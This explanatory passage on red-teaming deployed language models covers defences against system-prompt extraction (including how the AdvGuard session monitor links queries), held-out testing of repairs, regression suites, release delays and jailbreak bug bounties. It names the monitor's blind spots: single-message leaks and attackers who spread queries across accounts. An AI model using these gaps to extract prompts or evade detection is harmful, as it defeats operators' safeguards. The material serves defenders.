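Instructions usually have to stay in the prompt. Nayan and colleagues compared several ways of protecting them on four open models, including GPT-2 from 2019. They used two attackers, PLeak and LeakAgent, which revise their queries after seeing the replies. The figures below are the lowest and highest across the eight combinations of model and attacker. The similarity score approaches 1 as the attacker's reconstruction gets closer in meaning to the real prompt.

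| Defence | Full prompt recovered | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–98% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions around the user's message | 37–95% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 9–33% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt rewritten to be harder to extract | 1–14% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper, which replaces replies that seem to leak | 0–3% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard, which detects linked queries | 1–9% | 0.02–0.25 |

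Protective instructions were the easiest fix for an operator to apply, but also the weakest. AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues' own system, did about as well as PromptKeeper. It requires access only to users' messages, while PromptKeeper also requires control over how the model generates replies.

AdvGuard looks for a series of related questions in one user's session:

1. A small classifier scores each new message on its own and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt.
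2. The program compares the message with earlier ones and links it to the most similar, if they are similar enough. Linked messages form a group.
3. Once a group contains 30 messages, the program adds up the similarity of all its links and checks whether the total is unusually high. Thirty messages joined by links of 0.8 would score 29 × 0.8 = 23.2, while a question with two follow-ups would score 1.6.
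4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in any unusual group. If it classifies the group as an attack, the program blocks the rest of the session.

To test AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues mixed each attacker's queries with nine times as many harmless ones, such as maths problems and general questions. AdvGuard detected between 91.1% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the team mixed attack queries into harmless multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard detected all of them, with a similar rate of false alarms. When they left one family of attacks out of training at a time, AdvGuard still detected an average of 99.98% of that family's queries. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

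Real traffic would be harder to screen, because attacks would rarely make up a tenth of it. If 100 of 100,000 messages were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean flagging about 3,400 harmless messages. The rate varied between test workloads, and several produced hardly any false alarms, so an operator should measure it on its own customers' messages before blocking anyone.

The requirement for 30 related messages is a bigger limitation. Most of the models that leaked in the OpenRouter survey leaked after a single message, and only AdvGuard's first classifier can help against an attack that short. That classifier alone detected at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another. The threat model also leaves out attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

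### Checking a repair on attacks it has not seen

Suppose the bookshop's team tries two repairs for the leaked endings. One is a filter that blocks messages containing words common in the successful attacks, such as "sequel" and "suspect". The other deletes the endings from the plot notes. The team sends 100 attacks that it used to design the filter, 100 different attacks that it had set aside, and 200 ordinary questions from customers. These numbers are invented:

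| Test set | No repair | Word filter | Endings deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in the repair: successes out of 100 | 82 | 0 | 2 |
| Held-out attacks: successes out of 100 | 79 | 64 | 3 |
| Legitimate requests: refusals out of 200 | 2 | 46 | 3 |

The word filter succeeds completely on the first row, but the second row shows that it blocked particular wordings and left most of the weakness in place. The third row shows the harm to customers, who now get a refusal when they ask whether a detective series has a sequel. Deleting the endings works on all three rows. The few attacks that still succeed may be lucky guesses, or the model may have memorised the novel.

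The "no repair" column has to come from a new run. Otherwise, a team that collected 100 attacks that each worked once might record 100 successes as the starting point. If those prompts work again only 15% of the time, a repair that did nothing would then seem to cut successes from 100 to about 15.

Some held-out attacks test a fix more rigorously than others. New wordings of the same trick are the easiest test. A different attack method, like the two that Guo and colleagues kept out of training, is a harder test, and so is the same method applied to another subject or in another language. A team that adjusts its fix after seeing the held-out results needs a new held-out set, because the old one has influenced the fix.

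All the attacks in the table date from before the repair, and a real attacker would adapt to it. The team should therefore also rerun the automated search on the repaired system, with the original budget. If the search finds a new way through but needs ten times as many attempts as before, the repair has made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

### Regression tests after every update

A repair can stop working when the provider releases a new model, or when the shop edits its system prompt, connects another tool or replaces its filter. A regression test reruns old attacks after such changes to check that the repairs still work. A new model may do worse than the one it replaces, as Claude Fable 5.1 apparently did compared with Fable 5 in the outside study of Anthropic's models.

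The suite should contain several variants of each confirmed attack, the planted markers for detecting leaks, and a fixed set of legitimate requests. The team should run each attack many times. Suppose an attack failed in all 50 attempts after the repair but succeeds in three of 50 after an update. If the true success rate were still no more than 1%, three or more successes would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the repair has probably weakened. But in a suite of 200 attacks, that threshold would produce about three false alarms. The team can check for these by rerunning the flagged attacks a few hundred times.

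Passing the test suite shows only that old failures have not returned, so the team should run a new search from time to time and add the results. The team should also keep some attacks private so that developers can't train on them.

### When a finding should delay a release

When a test produces a finding that the plan lists as grounds for delay, the team has to judge how much harm the failure could do before a fix is ready. If the bookshop's assistant gives away the ending of a book, the fix can wait for next week's update. If it gives one customer another customer's address, the launch should wait, even if the attack works only once in a thousand tries, because a simple script can make a thousand tries in an afternoon.

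A developer that hosts its own model can add a filter or switch off a feature after launch. If it publishes the weights, people can keep using the copies they have downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave out the filters. A failure that a hosted service could handle with an external classifier may therefore be a good reason to delay an open-weight release.

Peng and colleagues note that the effectiveness of rapid response depends on how soon the developer notices an attack and on the kind of misuse involved. Quick repairs offer reasonable protection when harm builds up over many uses, as with spam, but little when one complete answer could cause serious harm. When red-teaming finds an attack that could produce such an answer, the developer should delay the release until the repair has passed the held-out tests.

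### Outside reports and bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting failures. OpenAI considers such programmes a poor fit for model safety issues, but Anthropic avoided part of the difficulty by defining exactly what it would pay for. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Payment depended on how many questions the jailbreak answered, and a written scoring guide defined how detailed an answer had to be.

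No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Such results depend on who takes part and what they can gain. In the 2026 work, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty is therefore most useful as a source of attacks that the team's own search has missed.

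An outside report should go through the same steps as an internal finding. The team reproduces the attack, identifies the layer that failed and writes down the behaviour the attack reveals. An attacker model can then generate variants, as in rapid response. The team uses some of these in the repair and holds out others for the retest. Once the repair passes, the team adds the original attack and the held-out variants to the regression suite. The team should also ask why its own search missed the attack. If the attack used a language or method that the test never tried, the next test plan should include it.
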